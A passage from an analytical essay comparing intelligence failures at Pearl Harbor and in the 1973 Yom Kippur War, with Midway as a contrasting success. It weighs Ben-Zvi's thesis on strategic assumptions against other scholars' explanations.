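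The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* blames Americans for failing to imagine that such an attack was realistically possible, much as the congressional committee had called for "greater imagination". That seems wrong, or at least too simple, because American officers had imagined the attack in considerable detail. But their studies mostly assessed what Japan could do, while in late November the fleet's commanders were judging what it would do next. According to later testimony, Kimmel asked his war plans officer, Captain Charles McMorris, at a meeting on November 27 about the chances of a surprise attack on Oahu, and McMorris answered that there were none.

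The capability assessments also had a gap. Pearl Harbor was only about 40 feet deep, and in February 1941 the Navy Department told Kimmel that torpedoes dropped from aircraft needed at least 75 feet of water. In June it withdrew that assurance, but Kimmel still had no nets around his battleships in December. By then the Japanese had modified their torpedoes to run in shallow water.

### The messages that Hawaii did not see

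On September 24, 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships were in each. It also wanted to know when two or more ships lay side by side at the same wharf. An Army station in Hawaii intercepted the message but could not read it, so it mailed the text to Washington, where translators finished it on October 9. Colonel Rufus Bratton of Army intelligence thought the message showed unusual interest in Pearl Harbor. Other officers took it for an attempt to shorten the consulate's reports, or for ordinary spying like Japan's in Manila, in Panama and on the West Coast.

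Nobody sent the September message to Kimmel or Short. Washington rarely shared diplomatic intercepts with field commanders, partly because Japan would change its ciphers if it learned that Americans were reading them. In *Pearl Harbor Revisited*, a history published by the National Security Agency, Parker (2013) argues that the diplomatic messages would have been of no practical use to Kimmel beyond showing Japan's policies and intentions, because they contained no naval or military information. This may be true of the messages about the negotiations, but it is hard to accept for the September one. It would have shown Kimmel that Tokyo wanted the positions of individual ships in his harbor, which would at least have given him a reason to ask why.

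He would have learned much more from Japan's naval messages. Parker found that American stations intercepted 26,581 messages in the main fleet code and several lesser systems between early September and December 4. The Navy read none of these systems' messages as they came in. It had too few cryptanalysts and Japanese linguists, and it had assigned most of those in Washington to diplomatic traffic. When analysts read the surviving messages in 1945 and 1946, they found orders for carrier crews to practice with modified torpedoes against anchored capital ships. Other messages dealt with refueling at sea and carrying extra oil on the carriers' decks, which pointed to a target far from any Japanese base.

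### The lost carriers

American intelligence could not read Japanese naval messages, so it tried to follow the carriers by analyzing who was calling whom on the radio and by taking bearings on the transmitters. *Catching the Fox Unaware* (Hanyok, 2008) describes how the Japanese exploited this. The strike force disabled its transmitters, and Tokyo sent it orders by broadcasts that needed no reply. The carriers' regular radio operators stayed ashore and went on transmitting under the ships' old call signs. American listeners recognized an operator's personal rhythm on the Morse key, took a bearing on the signal, and concluded that the carrier *Akagi* was in southern Japan, although it was by then in the North Pacific.

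On November 27, a day after the strike force sailed, naval intelligence in Washington reported that all of Japan's carriers were in the Sasebo and Kure area, two bases in southern Japan. On December 2, the fleet's intelligence summary in Hawaii contained no information on the carriers. Kimmel asked his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, whether they could be rounding Diamond Head, the headland near Honolulu, without Layton knowing it. Layton said he hoped somebody would have sighted them before then.

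Kimmel later testified that there had been seven similar periods of uncertainty in the previous six months, so the blank had a harmless explanation. The belief that the carriers were at home also rested on a strategic assumption. American officers had listened to Japanese fleet exercises since 1927, and in these the main force always waited near Japan for the Americans to cross the ocean. Layton and Joseph Rochefort, who ran the Navy's radio intelligence unit in Hawaii, later testified that Japan might have been holding the carriers back for this decisive battle. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto had reversed the plan in January 1941, and the Americans missed the change.

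Hanyok's evidence supports Ben-Zvi better than most of what Ben-Zvi himself cited. American analysts kept the carriers in Japan on their charts until the morning of the attack because of fewer than a dozen bearings, all consistent with what they already believed. Layton and Rochefort said after the war that they had been unsure about the carriers, but Hanyok found that they expressed no doubt about the bearings or intercepts in their reports from the time. The deception still mattered, as it had in Germany's case. If the Japanese had simply gone silent in mid-November, the same analysts might have started to worry two weeks earlier.

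### The warning and the last morning

Kimmel responded to the war warning by sending two carriers to deliver aircraft to Wake and Midway, which lay closer to Japan. But he did not order long-range air searches north of Oahu, where the Japanese were approaching. He had too few patrol planes to search in every direction for long, and he wanted to save them for the offensive that his war plan required. Japanese radio intelligence noticed that the American patrols covered only the south and west, and Tokyo passed this on to the strike force.

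The War Department separately warned Short that hostile action was possible at any moment. He replied that he had alerted his command against sabotage, and nobody in Washington told him that this was not enough. The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) found that Short expected enough notice of an attack to launch his fighters, which needed four hours to get ready. It also found that Kimmel never told him the carriers were missing. Each commander could assume that the other was covering the danger he himself had neglected.

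On the evening of Saturday, December 6, Roosevelt read the intercepted first thirteen parts of Japan's fourteen-part reply to the American terms and said, in effect, that it meant war. The fourteenth part, which broke off the talks, arrived the next morning with an instruction to deliver the whole reply at exactly 1 p.m. Washington time, or 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii. Bratton thought the precise hour might signal an attack somewhere, and he spent much of the morning trying to reach Marshall.

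Marshall wrote a new warning to Manila, Panama, Hawaii and San Francisco shortly before noon, and asked that Manila come first if there was any question of priority. The Army's radio link to Honolulu was not working, so its message center used a commercial telegraph company. Short got the telegram hours after the attack.

The first contact in Hawaii came at about 6:37 a.m., when the destroyer *Ward* fired on and sank a small Japanese submarine near the harbor entrance. Frank, in *The Three Missed Tactical Warnings That Could Have Made a Difference*, recounts that the duty officer at fleet headquarters sought confirmation of *Ward*'s report rather than sound an alarm. There had been false submarine sightings before, so seeking confirmation was normal, though perhaps not ten days after a war warning.

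At 7:02 two privates at a radar station in the north of the island detected the largest echo they had ever seen, which came from some of the 183 aircraft in the first Japanese wave. They reported it to the air information center about 7:15. The lieutenant who took the call was there for training and knew that a flight of American B-17 bombers was due from roughly the same direction. He did not tell the privates that he was expecting only about a dozen bombers, and they did not tell him that the echo suggested at least fifty planes. The bombing began at about 7:55.

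Nothing suggests that the lieutenant was thinking about Japan's strategy. He had a plausible explanation, and no trained person was with him to question it. His superiors' assumptions mattered less directly. Short had limited the radar's hours, and Kimmel's headquarters had not supplied the naval officers the center needed to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Both commanders would probably have acted differently if they had expected an air raid.

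### Was the decisive evidence there?

Wohlstetter argued in her book that the United States failed to anticipate the attack "not for want of the relevant materials" (quoted in Lead and Gold, 2019) but because of the noise around them. Other reports pointed to the Philippines, Malaya or even a Japanese attack on the Soviet Union, and the officers who read the September request about Pearl Harbor had a stack of similar requests about ships in other ports.

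Ben-Zvi accepted that the signals were there but blamed the failure on strategic assumptions. Hornbeck's dismissal of the embassy's warnings is good evidence for this view on the question of whether Japan would fight the United States at all. The thesis is harder to apply to the question of where Japan would strike, because most of the people involved saw no indicators that conflicted with their assumption. They assumed that Japan would go south, and their best indicators, including the real troop convoys they watched gather there, confirmed it.

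Two later writers argued that the signals were much poorer than Wohlstetter believed. Ariel Levite, in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987), compared Pearl Harbor with Midway and concluded that in 1941 the Americans lacked high-quality information about the attack. Erik Dahl argued similarly in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) that general warnings are common before disasters but too vague to act on. He rejected the usual advice to show more imagination or connect the dots better, arguing that the important intelligence had not been collected.

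On Hawaii, Levite and Dahl seem to be right. The nearest thing to an explicit warning came in January 1941, when the Peruvian minister in Tokyo passed the American embassy a rumor that Japan planned a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor if trouble came. The rumor gave no date, and naval intelligence told Kimmel that it did not believe the story. Nothing the code-breakers read before December 7 named Pearl Harbor as a target. The unread naval messages came closest, but Wohlstetter could not consider them in 1962 because they were still secret.

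### Midway, June 1942

Six months later the Japanese navy tried another surprise attack, this time on the American base at Midway, more than a thousand miles northwest of Oahu. Rochefort and Layton were still in their posts. After Pearl Harbor, Rochefort's unit began working on the main fleet code, and by the spring of 1942 it could read parts of many messages. The political scientist James Wirtz, in a prize essay for the US Naval Institute, writes that these fragments showed Japan was preparing a large operation in the central Pacific and the Aleutians, and that its main target was a place the Japanese called "AF".

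Rochefort believed that AF was Midway because of its position on the Japanese map grid. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had taken over Kimmel's command, let him set a trap to check this. The garrison at Midway reported in an unencoded radio message that its freshwater plant had broken down. Soon afterward the Americans intercepted a coded Japanese message that AF was short of water. The test was good because the Japanese would have been very unlikely to send a message about AF's water if AF were anywhere else.

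On May 27 Layton told Nimitz that the Japanese would probably attack on the morning of June 4, coming from the northwest on a bearing of 325 degrees, and that the defenders would sight them at about seven o'clock, 175 miles from Midway. Nimitz later told him the forecast had been off by five minutes, five degrees and five miles.

Even this did not convince everyone. The Army on Oahu, which had to defend Pearl Harbor, thought the Japanese would attack there again. The War Department worried about a raid on the West Coast. Some officers suspected a radio deception, and Marshall said in 1946 that the identification of Midway had seemed "a little bit too thick". The suspicion was sensible, since a radio deception had fooled the same analysts the previous autumn. *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (Safford, 2020), an account by a wartime naval code-breaker, also describes a split inside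 naval intelligence, in which Nimitz backed Rochefort's group against a rival one.

Nimitz had several reasons to act on the forecast. Wirtz stresses his trust in the analysts, who explained how they had reached their conclusions when Nimitz and his staff asked. *Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016), an article in *Intelligence and National Security*, likewise centers on Rochefort's success in persuading Nimitz. But Nimitz also didn't have to be certain that the forecast was right. Safford reports the argument that if the Americans prepared for an attack that never came, they would look silly but their ships would have time to refuel and return, whereas if they failed to prepare and it did come, they would have another Pearl Harbor. Nimitz also positioned his carriers where they could defend Midway or, if the forecast was wrong, fall back to cover Oahu.

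Nimitz called one carrier force back from the South Pacific, and shipyard workers had the damaged *Yorktown* ready by May 30. The Japanese plan assumed that the American carriers would leave port only after the attack on Midway had begun, but they were already waiting northeast of the island. Their aircraft sank four Japanese carriers.

### What Midway adds to the argument

Dahl claims that preventing a surprise attack takes both specific tactical warning and decision makers willing to act on it. Both were present at Midway and absent at Pearl Harbor. The comparison improves on Ben-Zvi's five cases by including a success. It also holds much constant, since the intelligence officers, the enemy and the ocean were the same.

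But other things had also changed by June 1942. The United States was at war, so nobody had to decide whether Japan meant to fight or worry about provoking it. Nimitz only had to judge where the next attack would come, and everyone around him remembered Pearl Harbor. Midway therefore shows that precise warning and a receptive commander can be enough in wartime. It is weaker evidence that they would have been enough in November 1941, when Marshall and Stimson wanted Japan to commit the first overt act. The Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Dahl's book, *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, calls the comparison of Pearl Harbor and Midway his most convincing evidence, and the nine shorter cases that follow too cursory to add much.

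Dahl's requirement that decision-makers be receptive also leaves room for part of Ben-Zvi's explanation. The Army on Oahu and the War Department did not adopt Rochefort's view, although the intercepts supported it, and stayed focused on the targets they already feared would be attacked. If they had commanded the fleet, scholars might now study Midway as another case in which leaders trusted an assumption over the evidence. The danger in Dahl's account is that "receptive" could come to mean only "acted on the warning", and the theory would then explain nothing. Nimitz's questions to his analysts and his decision to allow the water test are useful evidence because they show that he was receptive before the outcome was known.

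Assumptions can also affect which intelligence a government collects. The clearest example is that Kimmel did not search to the north, although a shortage of aircraft partly explains this. The neglect of the naval code is a weaker example, because Parker attributes it mainly to a lack of people and misplaced priorities. Precise warning may also never come, and Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* to argue that military planners should not count on it. Short's plan relied on precise warning, because his fighters needed hours of notice to take off.

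### The four conditions in Hawaii

The people who controlled the response held strategic assumptions, but not always the one Ben-Zvi emphasized. Stimson, Morgenthau and Hornbeck shaped sanctions policy, but none of them set the fleet's alert level. The evidence about the commanders who did is McMorris's answer to Kimmel, the list of targets in Stark's dispatch and Short's reply about sabotage. All three suggest a belief that Japan would strike elsewhere first or that the local danger was ashore.

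This case is weakest on whether decisive indicators reached the commanders. Kimmel knew that war was near and that he had lost track of the Japanese carriers, but he did not know about the September request or the one o'clock delivery time. Short knew even less. Stark and Marshall had the diplomatic intercepts but not the naval ones. The radar report got no further than a lieutenant, and Kimmel heard about *Ward*'s attack on a submarine only minutes before the bombs fell. None of them had a clear warning of an attack on Hawaii to overrule. Stalin's situation was very different, because he had a date, a deserter and the German embassy's own preparations in front of him.

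Kimmel raised the right question twice, with McMorris and with Layton, but neither occasion led to a serious review. He could have asked his staff to work out what would follow if the carriers were not in Japan, and the Martin and Bellinger study from March already contained much of the answer. Washington missed a similar chance when Short's reply about sabotage arrived. Ben-Zvi's phrase "without reassessment" is therefore fair here, even though the evidence that should have prompted the review was much weaker than he suggested.

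A different judgement would have changed the response, at least for the first hour. Short could have put ammunition beside his guns and kept some fighters ready. Frank estimates that a battleship at sea needed eight to ten minutes to bring its crew to battle stations and close its watertight doors, so a prompt reaction to the radar echo would have left enough time. The basic plan for defending the harbor seems to have been sound, since according to the U.S. Navy, Nimitz reviewed it when he took command and changed nothing. But more warning might not have helped in every way. Nimitz later thought that if Kimmel had taken his slow battleships out to meet the Japanese, they might have sunk in deep water with most of their crews. The Navy raised and repaired most of the ships it lost in the harbor.

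## October 1973: how Israeli intelligence explained away the Egyptian build-up

In October 1973 Israel had most of the intelligence that Kimmel had lacked in Hawaii. Its lookouts watched the Egyptian army across the Suez Canal, which was less than 200 meters wide, its aircraft photographed the area behind the Egyptian front, and the Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, had a source close to President Anwar Sadat. Egypt and Syria still caught Israel unprepared when they attacked on October 6, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war that followed.

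AMAN, the military intelligence branch under Major General Eli Zeira, was responsible for warning of war. No other body in Israel evaluated intelligence, so the chief of staff, the defense minister and the prime minister all relied on AMAN's estimates. According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the failure, Zeira did not tell the army that war was coming until about 4:30 a.m. on the day of the attack. He said the attack would begin at 6 p.m., but it began at about 2 p.m.

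### The conception and its origin

AMAN's belief going into the crisis became known in Israel as "the conception", and the commission identified two parts to it. The first was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to attack deep inside Israel, and especially to disable Israel's main airfields. The second was that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. The first part was a conditional forecast, and AMAN could easily monitor the condition because Egypt could get the aircraft, or missiles that would do the same job, only from the Soviet Union.

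The forecast rested on good evidence. Israel had destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in a single morning in June 1967, and in early 1970 its aircraft bombed targets deep inside Egypt. After these attacks, Egypt's leaders regarded a war without long-range aircraft and missiles as hopeless and were asking Moscow for both, according to reports from inside their government in 1971 and 1972. A former Mossad officer, writing for the Israeli counterterrorism institute ICT, quotes from the material that the Mossad gave AMAN, including a report that Sadat told the Soviet leadership in November 1971 that Egypt was "not in a position to do anything".

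For 1971 and most of 1972, the conception described Egyptian policy accurately, and it rested on better evidence than Stalin's belief in an ultimatum. But the reports showed what Egypt's generals thought they needed for the war they had in mind at the time, a campaign to retake the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. AMAN assumed they would need the same things for any war. On September 17, 1973, less than three weeks before the attack, Zeira told the General Staff that Israel's air superiority meant the Arabs could not go to war for the moment, according to a 1996 paper that Moni Chorev, an Israeli colonel, wrote at the US National Defense University.

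### Sadat's smaller war

In October 1972 Sadat dismissed his war minister, who wanted to wait for better weapons, and appointed General Ahmed Ismail, who was willing to fight with what Egypt had. Sadat had given up on retaking all of Sinai by force. He now meant to seize and hold a strip of it to break the diplomatic deadlock over the rest.

The Mossad's source was Ashraf Marwan, an aide to Sadat and the son-in-law of the previous president. On the night before the war he described the plan to Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, in London, and Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* translates the resulting message. The Egyptians would build five or six bridges across the canal, advance about 10 kilometers, stop short of the mountain passes and try to hold out. Soviet-made surface-to-air missiles would cover the crossing. (Copple describes the plan as a breakout across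 the Sinai, but Marwan said that the results of the first stage would determine what came next.)

This removed the need for long-range aircraft. Egypt had wanted them to stop the Israeli air force at its bases, but as long as the Egyptian army stayed within a narrow strip beside the canal, the missiles only had to keep Israeli planes away from that strip. Egypt also had a substitute for the deterrent it lacked. Marwan said that if Israel bombed deep inside Egypt, Egyptian bombers would fire air-to-surface missiles at Tel Aviv.

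Marwan added that Egypt's new medium-range missiles were not yet operational and that twelve of its pilots were still in the Soviet Union learning to fly the MiG-23. AMAN was therefore right that Egypt had not met the condition, but it was watching for the wrong thing, as Koht had been in Norway.

AMAN had some chance to notice the change. Zamir later claimed that he had passed on information about the new strategy, but Zeira denied this. According to the minutes in Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, Zeira told Prime Minister Golda Meir on December 1, 1972, that the chance of an attempt to cross the canal was "close to zero" and that small raids or rocket fire were a little more likely. Zamir predicted that Sadat would "make a small war" together with Syria, but he too meant local harassment and did not expect fighting along the whole canal. The two services discussed a large offensive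 and a string of incidents, but neither described the crossing Sadat was preparing, on a broad front with a shallow objective.

### The alarms that passed

Meir had called that meeting because Mossad sources had reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. In the following weeks, news arrived that he had backed down. Lieutenant General David Elazar, the chief of staff, thought that fear of military failure had also held Sadat back at the end of 1971.

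A more serious alarm came in the spring. On April 24, 1973, Zeira told the cabinet of warnings that Egypt and Syria might start a war within the next month, The Jerusalem Post reported from the declassified minutes. He did not believe them. Shalom (2024) quotes him as arguing at the same meeting that Egypt knew it was militarily inferior and so was very unlikely to open fire in May. Elazar, the chief of staff, took the danger more seriously, and the army spent months on a costly higher level of alert. May and June passed quietly, which bore out Zeira's judgment over Elazar's.

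AMAN also gained confidence in its sources. Israel prepared for war in May, when the Egyptians held an exercise named Tahrir 23, but secret listening devices on the Egyptian side of the canal indicated that it was only a drill. According to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, this persuaded the heads of the defense establishment that the devices would give them at least 48 hours' warning of a real attack.

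The quiet spring did not clearly confirm AMAN's conception. Egypt and Syria seem to have considered attacking in May and put it off, partly because Syria was not ready and Soviet weapons were still arriving. If so, AMAN predicted the right outcome for the wrong reason, much as Indian officials did when the Chinese held their fire at Galwan. The political scientist Michael Handel (1977) also pointed out that a country that prepares for an attack may deter it, which makes the warning look false. AMAN could not tell whether Sadat had never meant to fight in May, had postponed the attack for other reasons, or had held back because he noticed the Israeli preparations. All three would have led to a quiet May, but only the first supported the conception.

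Zeira later described the effect on his analysts to the commission. The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* quotes him saying that an officer who sees troops massing along the canal "for the fourth time" does not take it as data of war, "but as data of a drill". Some discounting after false alarms is reasonable, but only if the new build-up looks like the earlier ones.

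### Tahrir 41

On October 1, 1973, the Egyptian army began another exercise, Tahrir 41. According to Copple, Egypt had staged such exercises near the canal every year since the late 1960s to get Israeli analysts used to seeing troops surge forward and then withdraw. AMAN knew what such an exercise normally involved, and according to Elazar's declassified testimony, reported by Ynetnews, it told Meir to expect brigade maneuvers.

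From the start, the scale of the build-up did not fit an exercise. In the last week of September, American analysts noticed that the Egyptians were maneuvering in whole divisions, with more ammunition and a more elaborate field communications network than in earlier years. The divisions alone proved little, because an improving army holds bigger exercises. The ammunition is harder to explain, because a week's exercise uses only a small part of what an army needs for a week of fighting. By October 5 the Egyptians had also brought up two divisions from the Cairo area. According to Marwan, that left an armored brigade, a Republican Guard brigade and four infantry brigades around the capital, with nearly all the rest of the army in the canal zone. The Agranat Commission called the deployment unprecedented in both its size and the way it faced the front.

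The preparations along the canal matched what troops would do in a rehearsal, up to a point. According to The Forward, Israeli lookouts that week saw large convoys drive into the Egyptian lines, sand ramparts grow higher every day, and Egyptians cut slopes down to the canal for rubber boats at dozens of points. Bridging equipment came forward too, and Marwan put the number of trucks carrying bridge parts at 150. An army practicing a canal crossing needs boats, bridges and slopes, and the Egyptians had practiced it many times. Albert Mendler, who commanded the only Israeli armored division in Sinai, still thought the preparations smelled of war.

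The Egyptians also cleared some of the minefields on their own bank, which were there to stop an Israeli crossing. This weakened Egypt's defenses against an army it claimed to fear. Analysts could explain the clearing as a safety measure, since soldiers rehearsing a crossing have to reach the water safely. But a rehearsal didn't require Egypt to weaken its defenses, and it hardly required slopes at dozens of places directly facing the Israeli positions, since the Egyptians had other stretches of water to train on.

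Egypt's announcements about its reservists seemed to support the explanation that the build-up was an exercise. About a week before the attack, Egypt said it was mobilizing four divisions of reservists for the maneuvers, and on October 4 it said it had released 20,000 of them. Copple counts this among the contradictory signals that Egypt sent on purpose. The figure deserved scrutiny, because four divisions would normally contain many more than 20,000 men.

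During the night of October 4 to 5, the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. The exercise did not explain this, because Soviet families had stayed during earlier exercises. A quarrel was possible, since Sadat had expelled most of his Soviet military advisers in 1972, but Moscow would have had to quarrel with both countries on the same night. Zeira called the Soviet move the most problematic sign. According to minutes described by Israel National News, he told the General Staff that he did not know why 11 Soviet transport planes had landed in the two countries. He still said that he did not see the Egyptians and Syrians attacking.

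By then, new aerial photographs also showed Egyptian preparations on a scale Israel had never seen. On October 5, AMAN's research department circulated a survey that listed the Egyptian measures in detail and conceded that some of them looked offensive. The department still rated the probability of war as low because it believed Egypt had not changed its view of the balance of forces. This is an unusually clear example of Ben-Zvi's thesis, because the analysts wrote down a tactical assumption that pointed to war and overruled it with the strategic one. Earlier in the week, the conception had influenced them less visibly, by making an exercise seem the natural explanation for each convoy.

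Israeli intelligence had also treated "exercise" and "attack" as alternatives, which was a mistake whether or not it accepted the conception. Several Israeli officers recalled that the Soviet Union, which had trained the Egyptian army, used maneuvers as cover for its 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia (The Wilson Quarterly, 2014). Marwan himself had earlier reported that a war might develop out of a large Egyptian exercise, and Zamir reminded him of this in London. Every sign of an Egyptian exercise was therefore compatible with an attack at the end of it.

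### The listening devices

AMAN's best chance of testing its estimate was to use the devices that had shown that Tahrir 23 was a drill. It called them the "special means" of collection. The journalist Howard Blum describes them as battery-powered bugs on telephone and cable lines buried in the sand outside Cairo, which could also pick up conversations in the rooms where the phones were. Changing the batteries would have taken a commando raid. In the summer of 1973 the Egyptians apparently found some Israeli equipment, and from then on AMAN ran the devices only for short checks. Only Zeira could order their full use.

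From October 1, Zeira's subordinates urged him to switch on the devices. Colonel Menachem Digli, who headed AMAN's collection department, told the commission that he pressed for this all week and was refused, according to testimony that Israel Hayom published. Digli argued that AMAN had built the devices for exactly this kind of uncertainty. Israel Hayom reports that Zeira refused because he feared losing the devices and was convinced that there would be no war.

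Zeira's superiors thought the devices were on. Elazar asked twice that week whether AMAN was using all its sources, and Zeira said it was. On the morning of October 5, the defense minister, Moshe Dayan, asked Zeira if anything was unusual on the Egyptian lines, and Zeira replied, "Totally quiet." Elazar said afterward that this had confused him more than anything, because he knew what the devices could do and took their silence to mean that all was well. When the commission asked Zeira why he had not consulted anyone, he answered that it was "not my nature to delegate authority upward".

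Accounts still differ on how long the devices ran. Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit that ran them, says that Zeira allowed only a technical check overnight, which ended by six on Friday morning. Zeira maintained that he had a document from the operator proving that they ran for more than nine hours, until eleven, and picked up nothing of value. The historian Yigal Kipnis supports Zeira, citing a telegram from that Friday that listed the lines the operator had monitored. Mohsen (2023), in *A battle for justification*, an Egyptian review of the roughly 6,000 documents that Israel released for the fiftieth anniversary, follows Langotsky's version and says that a single device ran for a few hours as a test. Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, suspects that Dayan was behind Zeira's conduct. Even by Zeira's account, the devices were off from Monday to Thursday, while the chief of staff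 was reassured by their silence.

Before Midway, Rochefort had run a test that could have shown his theory was wrong. Zeira told the commission that the devices were his insurance in case his analysts were mistaken, but he declined to use them because he agreed with the analysts.

The test was less certain to work than Zeira's critics assume. Noam Shapira, who collected signals intelligence on the Egyptian front, thinks it would have added nothing important. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* reports from the commission's files that at least 93 percent of Egypt's officers did not know on October 4 that they were about to go to war. The order to turn the exercise into an attack went out at the last minute, on paper. Most of the Egyptians AMAN might have overheard would have talked about an exercise and believed it was one, so even if the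 devices had worked perfectly all week, they could have made Zeira more confident.

### Why AMAN got it wrong

The Agranat Commission gave three reasons for AMAN's failure. The first was "obdurate adherence" to the conception, which the commission said had in practice become obsolete. The second was Zeira's assurance that he could always warn the army in time to call up the reserves. The commission found no grounds for this assurance, and Chorev adds that nobody outside the intelligence services had the knowledge to check it. The third was that AMAN had explained away the warnings of the last days before the war as an exercise in Egypt and a defensive deployment in Syria. The commission recommended removing Zeira, Elazar and Arye Shalev, AMAN's head of research, from their posts.

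These findings are close to Ben-Zvi's thesis, but they do not independently confirm it, because he wrote with this war in mind. The minutes and testimony published since then are better evidence, and they mostly support the commission's conclusions about AMAN.

In *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, Shlaim blamed psychology and the way Israel organized its intelligence. He noted that no major Western or leading Communist power gave a single agency a monopoly on evaluation, as Israel did. The monopoly did harm. In the first days of October, Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in Southern Command, wrote two papers arguing that the exercise was cover for an attack, but his superior did not send them on. The navy's intelligence department, which saw fewer secret reports than AMAN and paid more attention to what the Egyptian fleet was doing, also concluded that war was coming. Still, Shlaim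 doubted that any reform could eliminate surprise.

Handel was more pessimistic, and one of his arguments fits this case unusually well. A defender who thinks an attack is too risky for the enemy to try leaves himself unprepared, which makes the attack less risky. AMAN was probably right that a crossing against a fully mobilized Israel would have been reckless, but holding that view helped to ensure that Israel was not fully mobilized when Egypt attacked.

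Egyptian deception also explains a good deal, though mainly why the exercise was believable. The conception came from real Egyptian thinking in 1971, and Egypt, like Germany in 1941, built its cover story around something its victim already believed. It is harder to say whether Marwan took part in the deception. Egypt Today's *Israeli media says Ashraf Marwan was 'spearhead of Egyptian deception'* (2025) reported on an investigation that the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth published in September 2025, which gave him that description. According to Ynetnews' *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy after Israeli report*, the case rests on unpublished intelligence files and on false alerts that Marwan passed to Israel before the war. An earlier article, *A Question of Loyalty*, found the double-agent theory groundless. The Mossad also defended him, in a book of documents issued for the war's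 anniversary and described in Ynetnews' *Tales of an angel*.

The false alerts are weak evidence against Marwan, since an honest agent would have given the same alerts if Sadat had set dates and then postponed them. His last warning is stronger evidence in his favor. He gave the correct day and a detailed, largely accurate account of the plan, and put the odds of an attack at 99 percent. A deceiver would have had little reason to give Israel ten hours to call up its reserves. Marwan was wrong about the time of day, possibly because he was in Libya on October 3, when Ismail was in Damascus settling the last arrangements with the Syrians.

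Bar-Joseph's *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013) offers the best-known alternative to all these accounts. In his view, Israel failed to mobilize despite its wealth of information because its leaders believed the devices were on. He holds Zeira personally responsible, and accuses him of having also held back an intercepted warning on the evening of October 5. This belief explains the behavior of Elazar and Dayan better than the conception does, because men who expected two days' notice could tolerate many alarming reports, but it doesn't explain the behavior of Zeira, who knew the devices were off.

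Zeira's personality also does not explain why AMAN believed in the conception in the first place. The commission thought he was brilliant and much too sure of himself, but he had inherited the conception when he took over a year before the war. According to an essay in Small Wars Journal, vested interests were to blame, because everyone who has built a career on such a belief has a stake in defending it. This explanation fits Shalev, who had run research since 1967, better than it fits Zeira.

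### The four conditions applied to AMAN

AMAN clearly held the assumption. Zeira stated it in cabinet in April and to the General Staff in September, and the survey of October 5 relied on it. Twenty years later, when more of the record was open, Ben-Zvi still counted Zeira among those who had clung to it to the end, though he had come to think that other Israeli leaders had not.

AMAN also received indicators, far more of them than Kimmel did. It had the photographs, the lookouts' reports and the news of the Soviet airlift. Zeira says he never got a clear report of Sadat's change of plan in 1972. If he is right, the collectors are partly to blame for the failure. But a good analyst could have worked out the change from the equipment. Egypt was massing missile batteries and bridges without the bombers it was supposedly waiting for, which suggested that it might no longer be waiting for them.

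Shalev told the commission that he had reassessed, and that he had been flexible about the conception and ready to re-examine it from time to time. The commission found from his department's documents that its evaluations had never departed from the conception. AMAN's confidence began to waver on October 5, and that morning would have been the time to ask whether Egypt might attack without the aircraft. In the survey, AMAN considered only whether Egypt thought itself stronger than before. If reassessing means asking a question that could be answered either way, AMAN did not reassess until Marwan's warning arrived.

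The last condition depends on people outside AMAN, because AMAN only advised those who decided whether to call up the reserves. Elazar testified that he had ruled out war because AMAN was certain, so a different estimate would very probably have changed his recommendation. The commission thought he should have asked for a partial mobilization at the beginning of that week, even on the information he had. Kipnis thinks AMAN's estimate played a fairly small part in the outcome. He argues that Dayan and Meir were counting on secret diplomacy to keep Sadat from fighting, and that they faced an election within weeks.

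## Ben-Zvi's revision: the error lay in judging capability

Zeira was sure there would be no war, but some of his superiors were not. Dayan, the defense minister, began sending tanks to the Syrian front more than a week before the attack. This was a problem for Ben-Zvi's thesis that settled beliefs prevail over evidence, and he changed his account of 1973 to deal with it. He began the revision in *Intention, Capability and Surprise* (1990), which compared that war with the Sino-Indian war of 1962, and worked it out in full in the 1995 article, using parts of the Agranat Commission's report that Israel had just declassified. He now held that most Israeli leaders did change their minds about whether the Arabs would attack, but kept their old opinion of how well the Arabs would fight.

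The conception was an inference from capability to intention: Egypt could not win without long-range air power, so it would not attack. In the revised account, Zeira still believed all of this, while Dayan came to expect an attack but still thought the attacking armies would lose.

### Dayan and the Golan Heights

Dayan had said for months that Arab frustration might lead to war. On April 17, 1973, he told officers of the Northern Command that Egypt, Libya and Syria were on a collision course with Israel. Ben-Zvi treats such remarks as judgements of basic intentions, with no date or orders attached. But a week later, according to INSS, Dayan gave the cabinet reasons from international politics, history and Arab society for thinking war unlikely.

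Dayan's view of Syria changed in the last week of September. On September 24, the General Staff was discussing aircraft purchases when Major General Yitzhak Hofi, the northern commander, asked to change the subject. He was worried about the Golan Heights, a plateau that Israel had captured from Syria in 1967 and settled with villages. It had no barrier like the Suez Canal and no room to retreat, and Syrian tanks and missile batteries were massing opposite it on an unprecedented scale. The Independent puts Hofi's force at 77 tanks, against 800 in the three Syrian divisions facing him. Dayan told the staff to examine whether Syria might try a limited attack to seize some of the villages.

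The next day King Hussein of Jordan came to Israel in secret. Ben-Zvi writes that the king warned of an attack on both fronts and that this alarmed Dayan further. Historians still dispute what Hussein told Meir, as Brookings' *Enigma* explains.

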